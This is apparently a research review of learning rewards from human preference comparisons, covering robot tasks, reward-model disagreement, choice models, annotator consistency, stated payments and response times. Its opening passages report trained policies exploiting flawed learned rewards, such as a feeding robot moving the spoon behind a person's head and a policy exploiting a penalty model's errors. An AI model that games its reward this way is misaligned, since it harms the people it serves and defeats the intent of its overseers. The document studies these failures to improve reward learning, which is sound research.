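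The learned rewards relied on patterns that held only in the training data. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the trained arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, instead of a smaller absolute distance. The signed difference becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot received more learned reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them.

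*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a simpler example of a misleading pattern, from the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin, and no amount of play on such levels could distinguish the two goals.

The true reward would have predicted every label in the robot data, while the learned rewards missed between 2% and 7% of them, so the true and learned rewards were not strictly observationally equivalent. But the comparisons contained almost no information about the states that mattered, such as a spoon behind the head. The number of comparisons also overstates how much behaviour they covered, because 324 trajectories are enough to form 52,326 pairs. In practice this is close to non-identification, and the remedy is to add trajectories that show the missing behaviour.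 A few comparisons between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head would help identify the reward more than thousands of further comparisons of ordinary attempts.

Tien and colleagues then removed irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, which greatly improved the reaching policy. This did not help with feeding, where the misleading pattern involved the position of the spoon, which is relevant to the true reward. In a separate set of feeding runs, hiding a relevant input, information about the food, from the reward model cut the robot's success rate from 97% to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing input was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

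Errors in the labels also made the policies worse, although in theory errors reveal the sizes of reward differences. Accuracy on new comparisons was a poor predictor of policy quality. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards with EPIC, which is unaffected by scale and potential shaping. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels on the states in the training data, but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited.

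In the scratching task, policies still failed after the researchers added data, enlarged the network, removed irrelevant inputs and supplied perfect labels with all the relevant information. Performance rose sharply only when they gave the network an extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully, which was in effect an assumption about the form of the reward. Because the choice model was right and more data had not helped, this failure is also closest to non-identification.

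Tien and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from familiar behaviour, as RLHF does, and performance fell further. They had to estimate the penalty with another learned model, and the policy exploited that model's errors too. They suspect other versions of the penalty could work.

### Equally accurate reward models that disagree

Language models show a similar pattern. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models that were almost equally accurate. They sampled five responses per prompt from trained policies and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked those responses. Pairs that started from different pretraining runs agreed substantially less than pairs that shared one.

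This test does not require a known reward, because if two models rank the same responses differently, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement suggests that the data do not identify the reward on the new responses. All the models fitted the annotations about equally well, so their scores for responses unlike those in the data depended partly on the pretraining run. Labels on the trained policy's own responses would address this directly, while more labels on the original kinds of response would help little.

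Averaging several reward models helps only if their errors differ. When one reward model was used to pick the best response, other models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate that response too. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that models that differ only in fine-tuning are not diverse enough.

### People who know the reward

Researchers can make the choice model correct when programs produce the labels. Knox and colleagues wanted to know which model describes people, so they taught a reward function to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers learned a game in which a van drives across a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50. Each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, a coin adds $1, and a roadblock subtracts $1. After practising, each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. The researchers removed people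 who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

They compared the summed-reward model with the regret model, which scores a drive by how much value it loses relative to the best decisions. Suppose one van moves two cells toward the destination and another moves two cells away, at $1 per move. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The second van ends four moves farther from the destination than the first, so its regret is 4 and the first van's is 0. With standard logistic noise, the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first van.

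The regret model's average loss on held-out preferences was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the observed choice a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so the regret model's advantage is modest. Among pairs of drives with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the drive that improved the van's position more.

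The researchers then learned rewards from the same preferences under each model. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always led to near-optimal driving, meaning at least 90% of the possible improvement over random driving. With between 18 and 90 preferences, the regret model succeeded more often. In this game, enough data removed most of the harm from using the wrong choice model.

That result depended on which drives people compared. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model, because the first batch alone led it to drive worse than random moves would. They also needed a workaround because comparisons of equally long drives do not reveal a constant added to every reward. Without the workaround, the summed-reward model did extremely badly in games that can end at different times, even when simulated judges chose exactly as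 the model assumes.

A further test separated this problem from the question of how people choose. In 100 randomly generated versions of the game, each model learned from simulated judges who followed that same model, so both choice models were correct. The regret model still led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model at every amount of data, with and without noise in the labels. Its advantage in this test must come from more informative comparisons, which identify the reward better, reduce the data needed, or both.

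### Changing the judges to fit the model

If people do not follow the assumed choice model, developers can change the model or try to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested ways to change people's answers in the delivery game. They showed each drive's summed reward or regret next to it, trained people to compute one of these quantities, or changed only the wording of the question.

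| Intervention | Target model | People (treated / control) | Choices moved toward the target | Learned reward improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training in the same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
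| Training in a different game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The first intervention requires knowing the true reward, so it only shows what is possible. The last, changing the wording of the question, would take developers almost no extra work. The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices toward summed reward, while asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to encourage a third model instead moved choices significantly toward the regret model.

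In the most informative row, training brought people's choices closer to the summed-reward model. The choice model therefore became more accurate, but the learned reward got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that choices based on summed reward do not identify the reward function.

The two vans suggest how this could happen. An untrained person prefers the van that moves toward the destination, and a learner that assumes summed reward concludes that moves in that direction earn more. That conclusion is wrong about the points, but a policy that follows it reaches the destination. A person trained to add up the points is indifferent between the vans, so their choices no longer favor moves toward the destination. This explanation is incomplete, since displaying the sums improved the learned reward.

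Most of these groups were small. The significance tests also treated each answer as a separate observation, although each person gave dozens, so they probably overstate how certain the results are. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the improvements in learned rewards by comparing curves, without a formal test.

### Simulated judges with a different link

Kallus tested what happens when judges do respond to reward differences but not through the logistic curve. His simulated judges behaved as if a coin flip gave one of the two responses a head start of size s. When s is zero, the link is logistic. When s is 1.5, small reward differences hardly affect the choice:

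| True reward difference | Better response wins, s = 0 | Better response wins, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 50.9% |
| 1.0 | 98.2% | 56.0% |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| 2.0 | 99.97% | 94.0% |

If an analyst applied the logistic formula to each win rate in the last column, a difference of 2 would seem about 11.5 times as large as a difference of 1.

In the first experiment, a small neural network chose among 10 actions in situations described by 20 numbers. Kallus trained it on 1,000 comparisons and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As s grew, the policies trained with DPO earned less true reward. The best of the methods that do not assume a link earned the most at every value of s. It estimates the win rate at each reward difference that the current policy implies.

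Since both methods had the same number of comparisons from the same judges, DPO's growing disadvantage reflects the wrong choice model. More data would make its estimates more precise, but the relative sizes would still be wrong. A method that fits a new curve at every step also declined slightly. When s is large, judges choose almost at random between similar responses, so each comparison carries less information, and that part of the loss comes from having too little data.

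The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with another company's reward model as the true reward. For each of 5,000 prompts, a simulated judge compared two responses. The pattern was similar, but Kallus recommends reading it qualitatively because there were only four repetitions. The most stable alternative to DPO was a variant that compares pairs of comparisons and still uses a logistic loss. The two methods that estimate the link were noisier, and they mixed in a 5% share of the logistic curve to keep training stable.

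### Simulated judges who disagree

Aouad and colleagues tested their sign estimator, which picks the reward that agrees with as many choices as possible, on 200 simulated people. Each was based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. For each simulated person, GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability of preferring one response to the other in each of 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of 2,880 features to each person's probabilities and treated the average of the weights across the 200 people as the true reward.

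They measured error as the angle between the estimated and true average weights, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. They also counted the pairs on which the estimate and the truth favoured different responses. With 200,000 comparisons, the results were:

| Variance of people's weights | Angle, pooled Bradley–Terry | Angle, sign estimator | Disagreement, pooled Bradley–Terry | Disagreement, sign estimator |
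|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63° | 42° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 12 times the original | 74° | 50° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

Aouad and colleagues report that disagreement fell by about 40% at the original variance, but these figures give 29%. The reduction reaches 38% when people differ most. The simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry that the estimator's proof requires, so the method can work with at least some asymmetry. The method also beat an algorithm that used each judge's identity to sort people into two, three or five types.

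The wrong choice model explains at least part of the pooled fit's error, because fitting the same anonymous labels a different way reduced it. But even a twelvefold increase in variance raised the pooled fit's angle by only 11°, so much of the original 63° may have another cause. With 2,880 features, some combinations probably vary so little between responses that even 200,000 comparisons are too few to estimate their weights accurately. Errors in those weights would enlarge the angle but rarely change which response scores higher, consistent with the low rates of disagreement. A run with 200 identical judges would show how much error remains when nobody disagrees.

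### When the Bradley–Terry model is right but another method wins

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, asked whether developers need the Bradley–Terry model, since picking the best of several responses requires only ranking them correctly. They tested an alternative that ignores which responses were compared with each other. It labels every response as a winner or a loser, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the score. Within one prompt, better responses win more often against the same rivals, so with enough data the scores rank them correctly.

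One study ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models and two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. It treated the scores of a published reward model as the true reward, and simulated judges chose between responses according to those scores. To evaluate each learned reward, the researchers generated 500 responses to a prompt, selected the one with the highest learned score, and looked up its true score.

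The classifier generally did better than the Bradley–Terry model, including when both used the same type of neural network. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifier's performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose toward 38%.

The classifier probably did better because the labels held too little information for the harder task of estimating differences in reward. With cleaner labels, the Bradley–Terry model did better. But with noisy labels, increasing the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000 did not close the gap, so if a shortage of data is the cause, overcoming it takes more than 40,000 comparisons. The choice model cannot explain the classifier's advantage, because the simulated judges made their errors according to the logistic curve that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Under that model, comparisons identify the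 order of responses to each prompt.

The results are weaker evidence about training a policy with a penalty, because a score that ranks responses correctly but gets the size of the differences between them wrong would pass the test of picking one response from 500 and could still lead to the wrong policy.

Sun and colleagues also tested comparisons between responses to different prompts, which an earlier version of their paper had proposed, and found that they produced substantially better reward models. To find out why, they ranked ten responses to each prompt with the true reward model. When judges compared only the two middle-ranked responses, reward models often learned nothing useful from comparisons within a single prompt, and comparisons across prompts helped greatly. When judges compared the best and worst responses instead, the benefit of comparing across prompts mostly disappeared.

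This suggests that each label provides too little information, which developers can improve by choosing pairs that differ more. Two responses picked at random for the same prompt were about as close in quality as the two middle responses, so ordinary datasets probably have this problem.

The simulation may understate how hard it is for people to compare responses across prompts. The simulated judge could always subtract one response's score from another's, even if the prompt constants in those scores were arbitrary, but people have no such scores.

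## Studies of people comparing text

When people compare real chatbot answers, researchers have no true reward to check the learned one against. They can still test the assumptions behind the theorems: that a judge's choices vary randomly around stable preferences, that those preferences can be put in a single order, and that error rates follow a known curve, or at least a shared one. They can also collect data beyond the choice itself, such as how much the judge says an improvement is worth or how long the judge took to decide.

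### How often judges see the same pair

The theorems about the size of reward differences rely on choice frequencies, and the most direct way to observe a frequency is to have people judge the same pair many times. But Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that in practice at most one person usually labels each comparison. They prove that a reward model fitted to such labels still gives its highest score to a response that beats every other, if there is one. That result concerns only the order of the rewards, so their relative sizes still have to be estimated by pooling pairs that share a link.

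MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot responses, is unusual in having four labels for each pair. Even four labels are too few to estimate well how often people prefer one response to the other. If people prefer the better response 82% of the time, four independent judges will be unanimous for it in 45% of cases, split three to one for it in 40%, and tie in 13%. An analyst who converted these three results into reward differences would get infinity, 1.1 and 0, when the true value is 1.5.

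### Whether people repeat their choices

Asking the same person twice tests whether an answer is stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examines whether people like chatbots to use remembered personal information. Participants compared two responses to their own past queries, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten participants returned and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier answers hidden.

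| First answer | Same response preferred three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

An agreement rate of 68% is compatible with the Bradley–Terry model. A judge who picks the better response 80% of the time, with independent errors, repeats an earlier choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If all the pairs were equally close, each would have a reward difference of about 1.4. The same calculation gives differences of about 1.7 for the "much better" pairs and 0.9 for the "slightly better" pairs, where answers were less consistent, as the model predicts.

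These estimates are rough. The standard error of the 15-point gap between the two groups is about 11 points, even before accounting for the fact that all the answers came from only ten people. If a participant answered "about the same" the second time, the study counted that as a failure to repeat the choice. On the other hand, the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, so choices between more similar responses might be even less stable.

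The "slightly better" answers had low consistency, so the researchers kept only the clear preferences for their reward model, which left 291 pairs. This gives a cleaner test of whether the model predicts the right winner. But it also removes many of the comparisons in which people are nearly undecided, and the theorems use the errors people make in those comparisons to measure small reward differences. Ties are also informative, and a forced choice would have recorded a preference for each of the 148 ties among the 821 judgements that passed quality checks.

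People may find other judgements about text easier to repeat. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. In 24 repeats, they gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. This small test suggests that people can judge text consistently when the question is clear, but consistent similarity ratings do not imply consistent preferences.

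### Whether the answers express preferences

Low consistency could also mean that some people have no preference to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that survey respondents' answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their earlier answers. Survey researchers call an answer given without an underlying opinion a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF labels contain non-attitudes and preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

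Their evidence comes from ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. They looked in PRISM for cases where one person had rated nearly identical prompts and responses, and counted the two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, so annotators with many pairs must have been more consistent than those with few.

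In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, the response and the chatbot were identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of these cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences, largely according to whether the content gave people any basis for a preference. All 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so the percentages describe the reasons for inconsistency and don't measure how common it is.

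The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues examined three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. The same annotator's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. Two requests asked for a way to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, with different technical wording, and one annotator rated one of them 100 and the other 0.

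Annotators with below-median inconsistency also rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also change some verdicts, because a few votes can flip a close majority. The scale's upper limit may contribute to the 13-point gap, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

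This evidence about ratings doesn't directly show that pairwise choices are unstable. A rating depends on where a person places the zero point that day. Someone who rates everything 30 points lower on Tuesday than on Monday looks inconsistent, but the shift cancels when they compare two responses. The evidence is still a reason to test the stability of comparisons directly, as the three-day study did.

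### What unstable answers can still reveal

Inconsistent answers can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it. A random utility model already interprets such choices this way. It requires only that the considerations that come to mind favour A more often than B, so the person need not have a settled opinion before being asked.

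Non-attitudes do limited damage if people without a preference choose at random. Suppose 60% of judges pick the better response 82% of the time and the other 40% flip a coin. The better response then wins 69% of comparisons, and the fitted reward difference falls from 1.5 to 0.8, but the two responses are still ranked correctly. Non-attitudes do more damage when they are more common on some prompts than on others, because reward differences then shrink by different amounts, just as they do when the noise differs between prompts.

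Systematic influences are harder to remove. If judges favour the response they see first, randomising the order keeps the ranking right but makes the differences look smaller. Random order does not help if judges react to surface wording, because the wording is part of the response. The reward model will then learn a weight on wording, and the data cannot show whether people would endorse that weight on reflection.

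Ghafouri and colleagues also consider the objection that a richer noise model, such as one with separate parameters for each annotator, could account for all these effects. They reply that the problems need different remedies. A developer might discard non-attitudes, rewrite a confusing question and keep a real disagreement. The developer can't sort the answers by repeat consistency alone, because someone who always interprets "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" may be consistent while answering a different question from everyone else.

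### Cycles and the shape of the link

Stable preferences could still violate the Bradley–Terry model by forming a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. To find cycles, researchers need three answers to the same question and a judgement on each pair. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a dataset of human preferences between long answers, applied this test to AI judges and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These figures do not measure how often people's preferences form cycles.

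Even in human data, such a percentage would need a benchmark. Judges who flipped a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly also produce some cycles, because they make errors. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and a judge compares each pair once, the judge produces a cycle 12.7% of the time. To reject the model, researchers would have to find more cycles than the fitted rewards predict, or a cycle that persists when people judge each pair many times.

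Some work on cyclic preferences uses constructed cycles rather than cycles that people produced. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built its cycles from UltraFeedback by changing the criterion between comparisons, so that A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on truthfulness. People might change criteria in this way, but the constructed data are not evidence that they do.

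Data cleaning can also hide intransitive preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human preferences as often intransitive, and its data pipeline corrects or down-weights comparisons in cycles that contradict a trusted reward model, so the cleaned labels no longer show how often cycles occurred. Compared with annotation by people alone, combining people with AI raised human agreement from 81% to 93% on objective preferences and from 76% to 84% on subjective ones.

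The logistic link is harder to test than transitivity because other plausible curves are similar to it. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains that analysts usually prefer the logistic curve to the normal one because its heavier tails fit real data better and it is easier to compute. If we scale both curves so that a certain reward difference gives a 73.1% chance of winning, a difference three times as large gives 95.3% under the logistic curve and 96.8% under the normal one. Distinguishing these figures by two standard errors would take about 800 judgements of a single pair, even if we already knew that its reward difference was three times as large. A dataset with one label per pair can test the curve only by pooling pairs, which requires further assumptions about their rewards.

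### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum ask people directly how much better one response is than another, which avoids relying on the link. Five labelers judged more than 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset, and stated how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. In one pair, the worse response to a question about data structures was just the error message "#NAME?", and the stated value of the improvement was 6.34. In another, the value was 0.13 because both responses explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, though one was more formal and informative. The labelers reported that stating a payment took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response.

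Asking labelers how much they would pay for a better answer could put their preferences across prompts in a common unit, which ordinal labels lack. If a labeler would pay five times as much to correct a piece of medical advice as to improve a film recommendation, training can give the medical answer five times the weight. Payments still leave an unknown constant in the reward for each prompt, but policy training does not need it.

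This reading depends on three assumptions:

- An extra dollar must be worth the same to a labeler whatever the prompt and however much they have already spent. Economists call this quasi-linear utility.
- Stated payments must be proportional to what people would really pay. No money changed hands in the study. If everyone doubled their true values, only the unit would change, but if they exaggerated more for serious-sounding questions, the trade-offs would be wrong.
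- Labelers must have equally spread-out values. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's payments by their standard deviation, which removes differences in how people use money but also any real differences in how much they care.

To test the quality of the data, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the payments and another on ordinary preference labels with DPO. On held-out pairs, the squared error between the implied reward differences and the payments was 55.92% lower for the model trained on payments. They take this as evidence that payments contain information the Bradley–Terry model fails to extract from choices.

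The comparison favours the first model, because it is judged on the quantity it was trained to predict. The error also depends on the units of the rewards. Suppose three payments are 1, 2 and 3, and a model trained on choices gives differences of 2, 4 and 6. These differences are exactly proportional to the payments, but their mean squared error is 4.7. Unless the analyst first rescales the rewards to fit the payments, the error combines a harmless difference in units with any real failure to measure strength. Training on squared error also discourages large predictions when payments are noisy, so it could reduce the error even if the payments contained little information about strength.

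Whitfill and Slocum also object to the logistic assumption because, when they plot the payments for all pairs, the distribution is more sharply peaked than the logistic and its tails fall faster. But as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) states, the Bradley–Terry model assumes that the noisy difference in scores for a given pair follows a logistic distribution centred on that pair's reward difference. It makes no assumption about how reward differences are distributed across pairs. If a developer selected only pairs with a reward difference of exactly 1, the payments would all be equal, but the judges' errors could still follow the logistic curve. To test the assumption, researchers could ask many people to compare pairs with different payments and check whether the share choosing the better response rises with the payment along that curve.

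The downstream experiments are more informative because two of them compare the trained models with something other than the payments. In the first, labelers saw two models that gave different responses to only three prompts. They chose the better response to each prompt, stated their payments, and then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 trials, training on payments selected a preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 trials where the two methods selected different models, training on payments selected a preferred model 91.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for DPO. These last two figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when a labeler liked both models equally. The results directly support the claim that payments help with trade-offs between prompts, at least when people can consider all the prompts at once.

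In the second experiment, the reward was known, and training on exact reward differences gave an average reward 50% higher than DPO did. DPO received only the sign of each difference. These labels had no errors, so DPO could not learn the size of a difference from how often one option was preferred. The experiment tested perfect information about preference strength, so it does not show how useful human payments would be.

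The third experiment trained a chatbot on the real payments:

| Measure on real data | DPO | Training on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs with a substantive difference | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
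| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on payments was no better at producing preferred responses overall, but it did better where the stakes were higher and worse on style, which is the trade-off the method is meant to make. The payment-weighted score again uses the training signal, so the importance ratings and the benchmark are better evidence. Whitfill and Slocum describe the benchmark result as almost 55% more wins, an increase of 2.1 percentage points.

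### What response times can prove

Response times can also indicate how strong a preference is, and the judge doesn't have to answer an extra question. People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) proves that this regularity can replace assumptions about the distribution of the noise.

They start from a problem with choice frequencies. If someone chooses x over y 60% of the time, x need not have the higher utility. The person might slightly favour x on most occasions and strongly favour y on the rest. Let v be the utility difference that the person perceives on one occasion, which averages out to the true difference u(x) − u(y). They choose x when v is positive and y when it is negative, and they answer faster the further v is from zero. If p is the probability of choosing x, and F_x(t) and F_y(t) are the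 shares of x choices and y choices made within time t, the theorem's condition is:

p · F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F_y(t) for every t

The condition requires that, within any time limit, x is chosen at least as often as y. Faster answers come from larger perceived differences, so each time limit corresponds to some minimum size s. For every s, then, v is above s at least as often as it is below −s. The average of v therefore can't be negative, so x has at least as high a utility as y.

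Suppose perceived differences of 8, 3 and 2 take two, four and six seconds. Two people who both choose x 60% of the time might then answer as follows:

| Perceived differences | Choices within 3 seconds | Within 5 seconds | Within 7 seconds | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 in 60% of cases, −2 in 40% | None | x 60%, y 0% | x 60%, y 40% | +1.0 |
| +3 in 60% of cases, −8 in 40% | x 0%, y 40% | x 60%, y 40% | x 60%, y 40% | −1.4 |

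The first person satisfies the condition, so the analyst can correctly conclude that x is better. The second does not, because the fast choices all favour y. In that case the theorem does not show which option is better, but applying it keeps the analyst from wrongly concluding that x is.

With symmetric noise, response times can also order the sizes of utility differences. The perceived difference exceeds the true one half the time, and the choices made then are the fastest choices of the better option. If x wins 80% of the time, these choices are the fastest 62.5% of its wins, since 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The slowest of them takes as long as a choice made at exactly the true difference. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, describe how the 2021 paper uses this response time to compare pairs that share an option. If it is shorter for x against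 z than for y against z, x must be better than y, even if nobody has compared x with y and the noise differs between the pairs.

By the same reasoning, response times could help measure trade-offs between prompts. If a medical improvement is worth twice as much as a film improvement but judges are twice as noisy about it, the two win rates are the same, but judges would reach the relevant point in the distribution of response times sooner on the medical prompt. That would show that the medical improvement is worth more. This works only if judges take equally long to respond to the same perceived difference on both prompts.

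The method has performed well on short, simple choices. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani report that it correctly predicted 81% of new choices between snacks in the 2021 paper. They also applied it to two datasets of choices between gambles, where it correctly predicted 76% and 72% of new choices, while standard models with an assumed utility function and noise distribution predicted at most 60% and 59%. To predict exact choice frequencies, they used a version that assumes the same noise distribution for every pair, and the advantage disappeared. All these tests require people to face the same choice many times, which rarely happens in RLHF datasets.

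Other methods avoid some of this repetition by making stronger assumptions. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add the most information when preferences are strong. People then choose the same option almost every time, so choice frequencies no longer distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one, but response times still can. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times reduced errors in identifying the best option. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) presents a training objective that prevents small errors in the response-time model from biasing the learned reward.

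When people compare text, these methods do not separate how much a difference matters from how easy it is to notice. A judge may spot a spelling mistake in two seconds but need several minutes to recognise dangerous medical advice. The faster choice would look like the stronger preference, although the medical advice matters far more. Error rates have the same weakness. Long responses also take longer to read, whatever the judge thinks of them.

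### Ranking comparisons by strength

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to rely on response times only where they are comparable. The method groups comparisons, for example by annotator, ranks those within each group from fastest to slowest, and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger reward differences. Because it uses only the order of the times, a slow reader or an occasional long pause has less influence than in a method that uses the times themselves.

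Suppose one annotator makes three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. ResponseRank ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an anchor with a fixed score of zero at the bottom, so that the reward difference between the preferred and rejected responses should be positive in every comparison. It scores the ranking with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the logit formula by picking the strongest comparison first, then the strongest of the rest, and so on. Reward differences of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5 give the observed ranking a probability of 16%. Three equal differences with the same average give it only 9%, so training favours differences in the observed order. With a single comparison in a group, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

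Debreu's theorem uses choice frequencies to rank reward differences. Response times can provide the same kind of ranking without repeated judgements, and with rich enough comparisons that ranking can determine the reward up to location and scale. This assumes that faster choices reflect stronger preferences within each group. The assumption may fail if an annotator's group contains both easy cooking questions and difficult legal ones. Smaller groups make it more plausible but leave fewer comparisons to rank against each other.

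In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model using 61–83% as much data. On MultiPref's human labels, however, response times did not help, even after the researchers grouped comparisons by annotator and text length. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotation task may explain this, because the recorded times also included rating the strength of preferences, judging separate qualities and writing justifications.

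They tried two other signals of preference strength. Using annotators' statements of whether a preference was clear or slight raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points and matched the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs.

The signal that worked was therefore a coarse choice frequency. The Bradley–Terry baseline used no information about preference strength, so part of the gain may come from the repeated labels rather than the ranking method. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all four labels separately would give it the same frequencies and help distinguish these explanations. The 30% reduction is in the number of pairs, and measuring agreement on each pair required four labels instead of one.
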